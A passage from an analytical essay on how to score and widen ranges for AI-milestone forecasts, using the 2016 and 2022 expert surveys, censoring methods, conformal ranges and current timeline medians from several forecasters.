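| Experts' own | 15 and 55 years | 40 + 55 = 95 | 1.3 + 4.6 = 5.9 |
| Half to double the median | 17.5 and 70 years | 52.5 + 80 = 132.5 | 1.4 + 6.1 = 7.5 |
| Clinical, 0.25 to 3 | 8.75 and 105 years | 96 + 0 = 96 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Exponential, 0.15 to 3.3 | 5.3 and 116 years | 111 + 0 = 111 | 3.1 + 0 = 3.1 |

(In each sum, the first number is the width and the second is the penalty for missing. For the log column, take the natural logarithm of every time first. The experts' width is ln(55/15) = 1.3, and their penalty is 10 × ln(15/9.5) = 4.6.)

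Scored in years, the experts' range does slightly better than the clinical one, even though only the clinical range contained the outcome. The clinical range scores worse because it ends 50 years later, and 50 years of extra width adds almost as much penalty as missing the outcome by 5.5 years. Scored in logs, those 50 years are a factor of 1.9 and add a penalty of 0.65, while the miss is a factor of 1.6 and adds 4.6.

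Scoring on a log scale measures relative error, which suits multiplicative bands better because they assume that errors grow in proportion to the wait. It also limits the influence of a few distant milestones. If you applied the clinical multiples to all 32 medians from 2016 and added up the widths in years, the four longest forecasts would account for 38% of the total. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about epidemics, where large outbreaks dominate an average of unadjusted errors.

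Scoring in logs remains proper because taking logs doesn't change the order of the dates. A 10% chance of arrival within 15 years is also a 10% chance that the log of the wait is below ln 15. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the quantile loss stays proper when you apply any non-decreasing function to all the times, so an honest forecaster has no reason to change the range. But the scale can change which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, as it does here, so forecasters should agree on it before they know the outcomes.

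The logarithmic score avoids the choice between years and log years. It is −ln of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Switching from years to log years adds the same amount to every forecaster's score for a given milestone, so the differences between scores stay the same.

The log score can disagree with the interval scores, though, because it ignores how far a forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. One was centred on 60 with a wide spread, and the other on 80 with a narrower spread. The first did better on the log score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second did better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, because it was closer. It scored 88.9 and the first scored 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

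The weighted interval score also shows how much of the Putnam result comes from the median, which all four ranges share. Calculated in logs from the median and the 80% range, the score is 0.83 for the experts and 0.60 for the clinical band. In both cases, the median was far from the actual outcome.

### Milestones that haven't arrived

Most of the 2016 milestones had not arrived when anyone last checked the whole list, so nobody can calculate full scores for those forecasts. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) had the same problem in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, with flood forecasts that covered only seven days. They chose one cutoff, replaced every later time with it in both the forecast and the outcome, and then scored as usual.

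At the end of 2022, 6.58 years after the survey, the method gives these interval scores in years:

| Milestone | Stated range | Range after the cut | Outcome after the cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2 to 10 | 2 to 6.58 | 6.58 | 4.6 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 6.58 | 4 + 5.8 = 9.8 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15 to 55 | 6.58 to 6.58 | 6.58 | 0 |

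The Putnam forecast scores zero because its range starts after the cutoff and the milestone hadn't arrived by then. If the milestone had arrived two years before the cutoff, the forecast would have scored 20.

The cut has to apply to milestones that have arrived as well. Taggart and colleagues show that a version of the CRPS that scores those in full and cuts only the others can rank a forecaster who expects everything too early ahead of an honest one. Under that scoring, a late edge far in the future is penalized only if the milestone arrives, which gives forecasters a reason to move it earlier. If we score the Putnam forecast again with a cutoff of December 2026, the experts' range becomes a single point at 10.5 years and scores 10, and the clinical range runs from 8.75 to 10.5 years and scores 1.75. The two ranges nearly tied in years before because the clinical range was penalized for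 decades that haven't happened yet.

To score a whole distribution, you add up the Brier scores only up to the cutoff. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% chance of arrival by the ends of the next four years. If the milestone arrives in the third year, the Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.42 and 0.25, which add up to 0.72. If it hasn't arrived after four years, they are 0.01, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.25, which add up to 0.42. The simpler log score is −ln of the forecast density at the time of arrival or, if the milestone hasn't arrived by the cutoff, −ln of the forecast probability of arrival after the cutoff.

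These methods also work for forecasts that include a chance that the event never happens, but not for an average waiting time, because two forecasts can be identical up to the cutoff and still have different averages. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score based on outcomes up to a cutoff can encourage forecasters to state their true average. Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem.

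If forecasts have different but known cutoffs, you can cut each one at its own cutoff. Medical studies are harder because patients drop out at unpredictable times. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) average the score over the times at which a patient's follow-up could have ended, using weights calculated separately from the forecast they are scoring. When they tested scores whose weights came from the forecast itself, a wrong forecast sometimes scored better than the true one.

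The worst option is to leave out the milestones that haven't arrived. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 product failures and several forecasters. One forecaster knew most of what determined each failure time and used it correctly. Another knew the same things but expected the unknown part of the wait to take half as long as it did. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the forecaster who expected failures too early had the better CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). When all the products were scored with a cutoff at six months, the correct forecaster did better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

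A forecaster who predicts short waits gets the early failures right and is wrong mostly about the products that are still working. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that selecting cases by outcome can discredit even the most skilful forecast available. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by outcome.

In the 2016 survey, the median ratio of actual wait to forecast wait was about 1.2, but it would be about 0.6 without the 22 milestones that AI had not reached by the end of 2022.

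### Five bands on the 2016 record

The comparison below uses all 32 milestones and has four steps.

1. Set the cutoff at the end of 2022. Levermore and Alexander agree on the ten milestones that AI had reached by then. (A mid-2023 cutoff would add the school history essay, on which they differ.)
2. Turn each band into a full distribution, since the log score needs one. Each side of the median gets its own half of a lognormal, with the spread that puts 10% of the probability beyond the edge. For the clinical band, the log spread is ln(4)/1.28 = 1.08 before the median and ln(3)/1.28 = 0.86 after it. The exponential uses its own formula.
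3. For each milestone that arrived, take −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to that calendar year, because Alexander gives only the year. For each of the others, take −ln of the probability of arrival after 2022.
4. Average the 32 scores.

For example, the median forecast for AI writing simple Python code was ten years, and AI could do it in 2021. The exponential distribution gives 2021 a 4.9% chance, for a score of 3.0. The half-to-double range gives it a 6.6% chance, for a score of 2.7.

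The fifth band is a lognormal with a log spread fitted to the milestones. Testing it on the same data would make it look better than it is, so each milestone's score uses a spread fitted to the other 31. The spread is 0.46 when fitted to all 32 milestones, and it stays between 0.43 and 0.48 whichever one is left out.

| Band | Multiples | Arrived before the early edge | Not arrived by the late edge | Mean log score |
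|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own ranges | Typically 0.5 and 1.9 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 3 | 1.08 |
| Half to double | 0.5 and 2 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 1 | 1.05 |
| Clinical | 0.25 and 3 | 0 of 29 | No cases | 1.20 |
| Exponential | 0.15 and 3.3 | 0 of 31 | No cases | 1.27 |
| Fitted lognormal | 0.55 and 1.8 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 1 | 1.05 |

(The coverage columns count only milestones whose edge had passed by the cutoff. Two arrivals in 2021 came at almost exactly half their medians, so the zero for half to double could be a one or a two.)

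The narrow bands score best. The half-to-double band ties with the fitted band, even though it requires no fitting. Its entire lead over the experts' own ranges comes from Angry Birds. The experts' range for that game ended at six years, which left a 5.8% chance that AI would still be losing at the end of 2022.

The wide bands score worse because they predicted early arrivals that didn't happen. By the end of 2018, the exponential implied about 6.4 arrivals, the clinical band 4.9 and half to double 1.5, but there were none. The interval score in logs, with the same cutoff, gives the same order, with means of 0.48 for half to double, 0.58 for the experts' own ranges, 1.10 for the clinical band and 1.57 for the exponential. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how the lognormal fills in the tails.

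The clinical band scores 0.15 worse per milestone than the half-to-double band. The 32 cases are not independent, because one advance in language models brought about several of the milestones. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04, and the result would be clear. The milestones fall into roughly seven kinds of task (language, speech and music, vision, programming, mathematics and physics, games, and robotics). If they provide only as much evidence as seven independent cases, the standard error is about 0.08, and the result is borderline.

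The comparison also tests almost only the early edges of the ranges, because only one milestone had passed double its median and none had passed triple.

### The same bands on the 2022 survey

The ranking reverses when the same bands are placed around the medians from the 2022 survey. Excluding the five milestones that AI had already reached, or may have reached, when that survey closed leaves 27. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT had reached five of those 27 three months later, and the other 22 were still unmet. The table shows the total log scores, with the 2022 forecasts scored at a three-month cutoff.

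| Band | 2016 survey, 32 milestones | 2022 survey, 27 milestones | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to double | 33.5 | 102.6 | 136 |
| Clinical | 38.3 | 32.8 | 71 |
| Exponential | 40.5 | 18.7 | 59 |

A milestone with a five-year median has about a one in 65 million chance of arriving within three months under the half-to-double range. The chance is one in 360 under the clinical band and one in 29 under the exponential.

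The size of the gap deserves limited weight, because a band specifies only that 10% of outcomes fall before its early edge, and the one in 65 million comes from the lognormal shape beyond that edge. The five arrivals were also one event. If we average their scores and count them once, the totals for both surveys become 54 for half to double and 45 for each of the other two, so half to double still comes last.

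I think the most useful result of the scoring is that a narrow band has a small advantage when the medians are roughly right, but loses far more than that when they aren't. The 2016 milestones alone can't show that loss, and leaving out one milestone at a time doesn't help, because the other 31 come from the same survey and the same few years.

### Which shapes the record rules out

The bands can also be compared with the outcomes without a score. Each distribution predicts what share of the 2016 milestones would arrive between any two multiples of their median, and the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share that did. The last column shows the chance, under each distribution, that none of the 28 milestones that had passed 0.4 times their median would have arrived before that point, if they were independent.

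| Shape | Before 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 | After 1.25 | Chance of none before 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0% | 21% | 43% | 36% | |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 3% | 29% | 34% | 33% | 39% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 34% | 4% |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 15% | 24% | 23% | 38% | 1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 18% | 23% | 18% | 41% | 0.4% |
| Log-logistic, b = 1.58 | 19% | 22% | 17% | 41% | 0.3% |
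| Clinical | 20% | 22% | 18% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Exponential | 24% | 18% | 15% | 42% | 0.04% |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 35% | 11% | 8% | 46% | Under 0.01% |

If the milestones were independent, the lack of early arrivals would rule out every shape except the narrow lognormal and perhaps the Weibull with k = 2. If they overlap so much that the 28 count as only seven, the chance of no early arrivals rises to 14% for the exponential, 21% for the clinical band and 25% for the lognormal with σ = 1, so none of these is ruled out. For the Weibull with k = 0.5 the chance is only 5%, which makes it the only shape here that the 2016 record gives much reason to reject after allowing for overlap. Its hazard is highest on the first day, so it is also the shape that would have given the highest probability to ChatGPT arriving three months after the 2022 survey.

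The 0.4 boundary was chosen after looking at the data and falls just before the first arrivals, so it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The clinical rule sets its boundary in advance, at a quarter of the median. Of the 29 milestones that had passed that point, none had arrived by then. If each had a 10% chance of arriving that early, this result would occur about 5% of the time if the 29 were independent, and about half the time if they amounted to only seven independent cases.

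Thirty-two outcomes are too few to measure a 10% tail well. If they are independent, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/32), or about 5 percentage points, so an observed share anywhere from zero to 20% would be compatible with a true share of 10%.

The record provides almost no information about the distribution's shape at the late end. The observed share of arrivals after 1.25 times the median is 36%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the predictions range only from 33% to 46%. More milestones of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the most similar distributions either. The lognormal with σ = 1 and the log-logistic with b = 1.58 differ by at most about one percentage point in any column, and telling them apart by the share of arrivals before 0.4 times the median would take more than 5,000 independent milestones.

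## Setting the multiples and applying them to current forecasts

A forecaster can take the multiples directly from past ratios of observed to forecast waiting time. This avoids having to choose a distribution, and thirty-two outcomes are too few to identify the right one.

1. Collect ratios from comparable forecasts. The forecasters, the kind of milestone and the length of the wait should all resemble the new case. Include milestones that haven't arrived.
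2. Find the middle ratio and multiply the new median by it, to correct for bias.
3. Use the 10% and 90% points of the ratios as the two edges.
4. If there are few ratios, move both edges outwards.
5. Publish ranges for new milestones and count how many arrive inside them.

Suppose nine past ratios are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. The middle one is 0.8, so a new median forecast of five years is corrected to four. The range runs from 0.3 to 2.4 times the original five years, or 1.5 to 12 years. Multiplying the corrected four years by the same two ratios would correct for the bias twice, giving 1.2 to 9.6 years.

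The real record is too small to support a confident correction. It has six dated benchmark and competition results, with ratios of 0.35, 0.57, 0.74, 0.94, 0.96 and something above 1 (using the experts' forecast for Olympiad gold). The median ratio is about 0.84, but with six independent cases we can say with 97% confidence only that the true median lies between the smallest and largest ratios. That range includes 1, so there may be no bias.

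The direction of the bias also depends on who made the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they forecast.

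A correction can go out of date within months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, so events were taking about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario didn't reach until five months later. These are different measures, but anyone who had lengthened the group's dates by half in February would have regretted it by November. When forecasters have just revised their medians, it seems best to leave the median alone and widen the range to account for possible bias.

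### Ranges from ranks alone

Conformal prediction does the third and fourth steps together. It ranks n past ratios from smallest to largest. If the new forecast is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of n + 1 positions: below the smallest, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. The late edge is therefore the ratio ranked at 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and the early edge is the one ranked at 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down.

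An 80% range needs at least nine cases. With nine ratios, the late edge is the ninth and largest. The formula still gives the ninth position when there are only eight ratios, so the range has no finite late edge.

| Past cases | Early edge | Late edge | Average coverage | Typical deviation for one set of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Smallest | Largest | 60% | 20 points |
| 9 | Smallest | Largest | 80% | 12 points |
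| 19 | 2nd | 18th | 80% | 9 points |
| 99 | 10th | 90th | 80% | 4 points |

(The range from four cases uses everything available and still falls short of 80%.)

As the last column shows, 80% is the average coverage over all the sets of past cases that someone might have collected. With only nine cases, the range's true coverage could easily be 70% or 90%. Ordinary percentiles would do worse. Spreadsheet software puts the 10% point of nine numbers just below the second smallest and the 90% point just above the second largest, and a range between those points would contain only about 64% of new cases.

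This method assumes no lognormal or other curve, but it does require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one wouldn't change the odds. A forecast made in 2026 is exchangeable with one made in 2016 only if nothing about the forecasters, the milestones or the pace of AI has changed in a way that affects the ratio.

If the 2016 survey's 32 milestones are treated as exchangeable cases, the early edge is the third smallest ratio and the late edge is the 30th. Some milestones had not been reached when last checked, so each of those waits is counted at its shortest possible length. The three smallest ratios are then 0.21 for theorems, 0.22 for the bestselling novel and 0.27 for the Putnam. That puts the early edge at 0.27, close to the clinical figure of one quarter. The late edge can't be calculated because far more than two waits are unfinished.

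The AI record therefore provides no independent support for the multiple of 3, which comes from data on cancer patients. Late multiples from other fields range from 1.4 to 5.

The early edge isn't secure either, because it would have missed the five milestones that AI reached about three months after the 2022 survey.

### Milestones that arrive together

Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 ranges, each with an 80% chance of containing its outcome. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half the ranges miss is about 1 in 400. If half the variance in the errors, on a log scale, comes from one shared cause, such as the overall pace of AI research, the chance rises to about 1 in 11. Each range is as reliable as before, but a government that has based a plan on each one is much more likely to see most of its plans fail in the same year.

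The conformal rule also has too few cases. If each of the seven kinds of task in the 2016 survey counts as one case, the widest range the rule can produce has only 75% coverage (6/8).

A forecaster can't remove the shared error but can disclose it by publishing a range for the pace of progress and giving each milestone's date at a fast, middling and slow pace. The forecaster can also commit to revising every range when one of them misses badly. For example, after AI reached the Putnam milestone in about a quarter of the expected time, the remaining forecasts for mathematics deserved to be re-examined.

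### A change of pace

The threat to exchangeability with the most evidence is that AI is now speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the evidence, which included performance data on unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

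The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers can't check much of the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

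A single doubling of pace stays within the early edge of the range. If a forecaster expected the old pace to continue, every wait would be half as long as forecast, a ratio of 0.5, and the range starts at 0.25. A one-off speed-up would have to exceed a factor of four to fall outside it.

If acceleration instead compounds, with the pace doubling every year, progress that would have taken T years at the original pace takes log₂(1 + 0.69T) years.

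| Expected wait at the old pace | Ratio if the pace doubles once, now | Ratio if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 years | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 40 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The ratio now depends on the length of the wait, so no fixed multiple fits. A multiple of a quarter is low enough only for waits of up to about 14 years. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

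These ratios apply only to forecasters who expected the old pace to continue. Someone who has already shortened their median because of METR's findings shouldn't shorten the early edge again for the same reason. If a median predates November 2026 or doesn't account for acceleration, the early edge needs to be lower than a quarter, particularly if the wait is long. Using only recent ratios would help in principle, but it would leave fewer than nine cases.

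### Pauses and stalls

A pause can delay a milestone by years but can't make it arrive sooner. If a forecast has a one-year median and a range of three months to three years, a 20% chance of a three-year pause starting immediately moves the early edge from 3 months to about 3.5, the median from 12 months to 16, and the late edge from 36 months to about 53. These figures use the same two-sided lognormal as the scoring of the clinical band.

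Lifland and colleagues condition their forecast on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same post. If the forecast helps persuade governments or companies to slow down, the milestone could arrive later than predicted. The late end of the range should either include the chance of a pause or be labeled as excluding it.

Progress can also stall without anyone deciding to stop it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In the same post, Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning training as fast as they had been. METR's estimate of a doubled pace came 11 months later. A stall could still happen, but this forecast suggests that its timing is hard to predict.

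A separate probability of a pause is easier to update than a multiple stretched to allow for one. A forecaster can give the range assuming no pause, the chance of a pause and a guess at its length, and other people can substitute their own numbers.

### Vague definitions

If reasonable judges could disagree by six months about when a milestone arrived, a range for it can't be meaningfully more precise than that. Applying fixed multiples to a short median can therefore produce a range that is too narrow. For a one-year median, allowing six months either way turns a range of 3 to 36 months into one that ends at 42 months and starts before today, since some judges may decide that the milestone has already arrived. For a 24-year median, the same allowance only changes a range of 6 to 72 years to 5.5 to 72.5 years.

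The milestones that people care about most are often vague. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks sharp from the valley, although climbers can't say when they entered it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists things that people might mean by a "timeline", including a system's first appearance, its effects in the physical world, the point at which humans can no longer change course, and a visible takeover by AI. Two people with different ranges may be timing different events.

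Forecasters can reduce the problem by naming a test and a judge in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute does this by asking when more than half its panel will agree that AGI exists. That event can be dated to a particular survey, but it measures when opinion changes, which might be some time after the capability appears. Ord prefers a looser definition. He argues that if the question is when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on the last 1%, some of which may stay human for legal or personal reasons unrelated to how powerful AI is. A looser definition is sensible for planning, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts to within a year.

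### Two current medians

Multiplying by 0.25 and 3 gives very different results for two medians published in 2026.

| | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | AGI, as the panel defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 |
| Median wait | About 1 year | About 24 years |
| Range of waits | 3 months to 3 years | 6 to 72 years |
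| Range of dates | March 2027 to December 2029 | 2032 to 2098 |

The one-year figure is rounded. Lifland and colleagues all think the milestone will likely arrive during 2027, based on several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI chooses research directions gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. All these dates fall inside or at the edge of the range from the multiples, but several of the methods depend on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement doesn't measure the total uncertainty.

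Including the panel's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 moves the median to about 2057, and the multiples give a range of roughly 2034 to 2118. The panel's middle half runs from 2039 to 2065, or about 0.54 to 1.6 times the median wait. The clinical rule would put it between 0.5 and 2 times the median wait. The panel's range is therefore nearly as wide on the early side but narrower on the late side, perhaps because the question cuts off at 2100.

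The two ranges don't overlap, partly because the milestones differ. The first requires only that an AI company would choose its AIs with no human researchers over a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The second requires AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could take over research at Anthropic and still be worse than strong professionals in another field, such as divorce law.

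But the definitions explain only a little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also put a 35–65% chance on AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and even that demanding milestone gives a median of about a year. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's findings, and some members have presumably changed their minds since, but the rest of the gap comes from disagreement about AI.

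Multiplying one group's median by fixed numbers ignores the other group's median, so the resulting range can't include that disagreement. A reader who trusts both groups equally could pool their forecasts by giving each range half the probability. With the same two-sided lognormals, this produces a median of 4 years and an 80% range from about 5 months to 49 years, or 0.1 to 12 times the median. Multiplying the pooled median by 0.25 and 3 would give 1 to 12 years, which misses both the imminent arrival that one group thinks quite likely and the long wait that the other expects.

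The pooled median falls in early 2031, after the first range ends and before the second begins, so neither group thinks arrival around then is especially likely.

### What forecasters publish for themselves

Some forecasters publish several points of their own distributions, which can be turned into multiples.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% points (years) | Multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
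| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports it | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1, 4, over 25 | 0.25 and over 6 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automate all coding at a leading AI company | 1.5, 6.5, 59 | 0.23 and 9 |
| Ord | Transform the world | 3, 12, 100 | 0.25 and 8 |

All three ranges start at about a quarter of the median, as the clinical rule's does, but their late edges are two or three times as far out as the rule would put them. This is weak evidence, because there are only three forecasters, they read each other's work, and nobody has scored their forecasts. Still, replacing Kokotajlo's distribution with the multiples would give a range of 2027 to 2038 and lose a late tail that extends past 2050.

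Even this well-documented forecast is reported inconsistently. Ord attributes to Kokotajlo a 10% chance that AGI will arrive after 2050. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo gives a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would put his 90% point before that year and his late multiple below about 5. The multiple still exceeds 3 if his 90% point falls after 2040.

Lifland's model gave a 90% point of 2062 for automated coding, but he moved it to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he had published 2030 instead for the same reason. By December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate, but within a year the evidence had moved toward earlier dates.

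### How far the medians moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI got later during 2025 and much earlier in 2026. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in April, the end of 2029 in August and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

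In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates were only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident because their evidence had improved. The largest revision of all came less than three months later.

Lifland's history shows what the early multiple would have done with these medians.

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | A quarter of the wait ends in |
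|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Early 2031 |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Mid-2029 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | November 2026 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Spring 2028 |

(Where AI Futures Project gives only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.)

The group now thinks it about as likely as not that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive at the start of 2028. If it does, three of these five ranges will have started too late, including one made less than two years earlier. The ranges all concern one event and one forecaster, so they count as a single case, but they show that a range starting at a quarter of the median might not start early enough.

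Other forecasters revised in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks a group of published forecasts and finds that people generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Only Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. Averaging a dozen medians therefore won't cancel out a mistake that the whole group makes.

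The revisions are also a reason to date any published range. A range built on Lifland's January median ran from spring 2028 to 2053, but by November his group considered arrival before spring 2028 a serious possibility.

### Planning on a broad range

Ord thinks people should plan around the whole range instead of deciding whether short or long timelines are right, because well-informed people still disagree and many of them individually have very wide distributions. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that they understand the question better than many people with equally good evidence.

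He warns officials not to use the uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date they prefer. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts also think it might not erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it may not clear until AI has arrived, when only blunt responses will be left.

Ord supports extra work on scenarios where AI arrives early, because the world would be least prepared for them. He also thinks people working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field, building an organisation or training students. By 2035 the leading companies and politicians could be different and unemployment could be high, so work tailored to today's circumstances might be useless.

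Ord's example is a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This conclusion depends heavily on the range.

| Beliefs | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Share of the book's value left |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's own | 20% | 80% |
| Half on each of the two current medians | 52% | 48% |
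| One-year median, multiples of 0.25 and 3 | 97% | 3% |

(The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

Ord says that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. With the pooled beliefs in the middle row, a five-year project is still worth choosing if it would do a little more than twice as much good as the best quick project, but with the one-year median it would have to do more than 30 times as much.

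The most direct reply to Ord came from a commenter who accepts broad timelines but thinks most people should focus on short ones. The commenter gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argued that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage because fewer people will have worked on the problem, less will have changed by then, and the danger is greater. They also expected such work to remain useful if AI comes late, but work designed for a late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early.

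So the dispute is more about how much a year of work achieves in each part of the range than about the range itself. If early arrival has a 20% chance and work does four times as much good in that case, early and late arrival deserve equal attention, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If work does more than four times as much good, early arrival deserves more attention. Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more valuable now because it is neglected. The commenter was most sympathetic to the objection that efforts to make a good future better, rather than to prevent a disaster, may achieve more if AI comes later, but wasn't convinced by it.

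A plan can account for both arguments if it has a fallback. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. In the same post, he calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027. An organisation might therefore finish its most important work before the early end of its range and avoid commitments that only make sense if AI arrives by the median date, such as spending its whole reserve.

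### Wording a range

Ord observes that when a forecast names a year, most people hear it as the date after which they can complain that the prediction failed. AI Futures Project found a related problem in newspaper coverage, which presented 2027 as the group's confident prediction, although it had never been confident in that year. A forecast arrival date should therefore come with at least two more numbers and a sentence explaining what they mean.

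For the first of the two current medians, a forecaster could write: "Our best guess is that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in about a year. There is roughly a one in ten chance that it takes less than three months, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than three years. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down." The panel's forecast needs different wording because it includes a chance that AGI doesn't come this century: "The typical expert sees a one in five chance that we won't have AGI by 2100. If we do, their best guess is around 2050, but it could plausibly come in the early 2030s."

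In a conversation, even three numbers may be too many. Ord has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to remember, but it leaves out the late tail and will need updating. Another commenter on his essay proposed giving the middle half of the range, as American universities do with applicants' test scores. Readers would need to know that half the probability lies outside it, or they would treat it as the whole range.

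Ord also converts Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. This lets readers see that even the most likely term has only about a one in three chance, without needing to know what a percentile is. A school could do the same with its pupils' graduation years.
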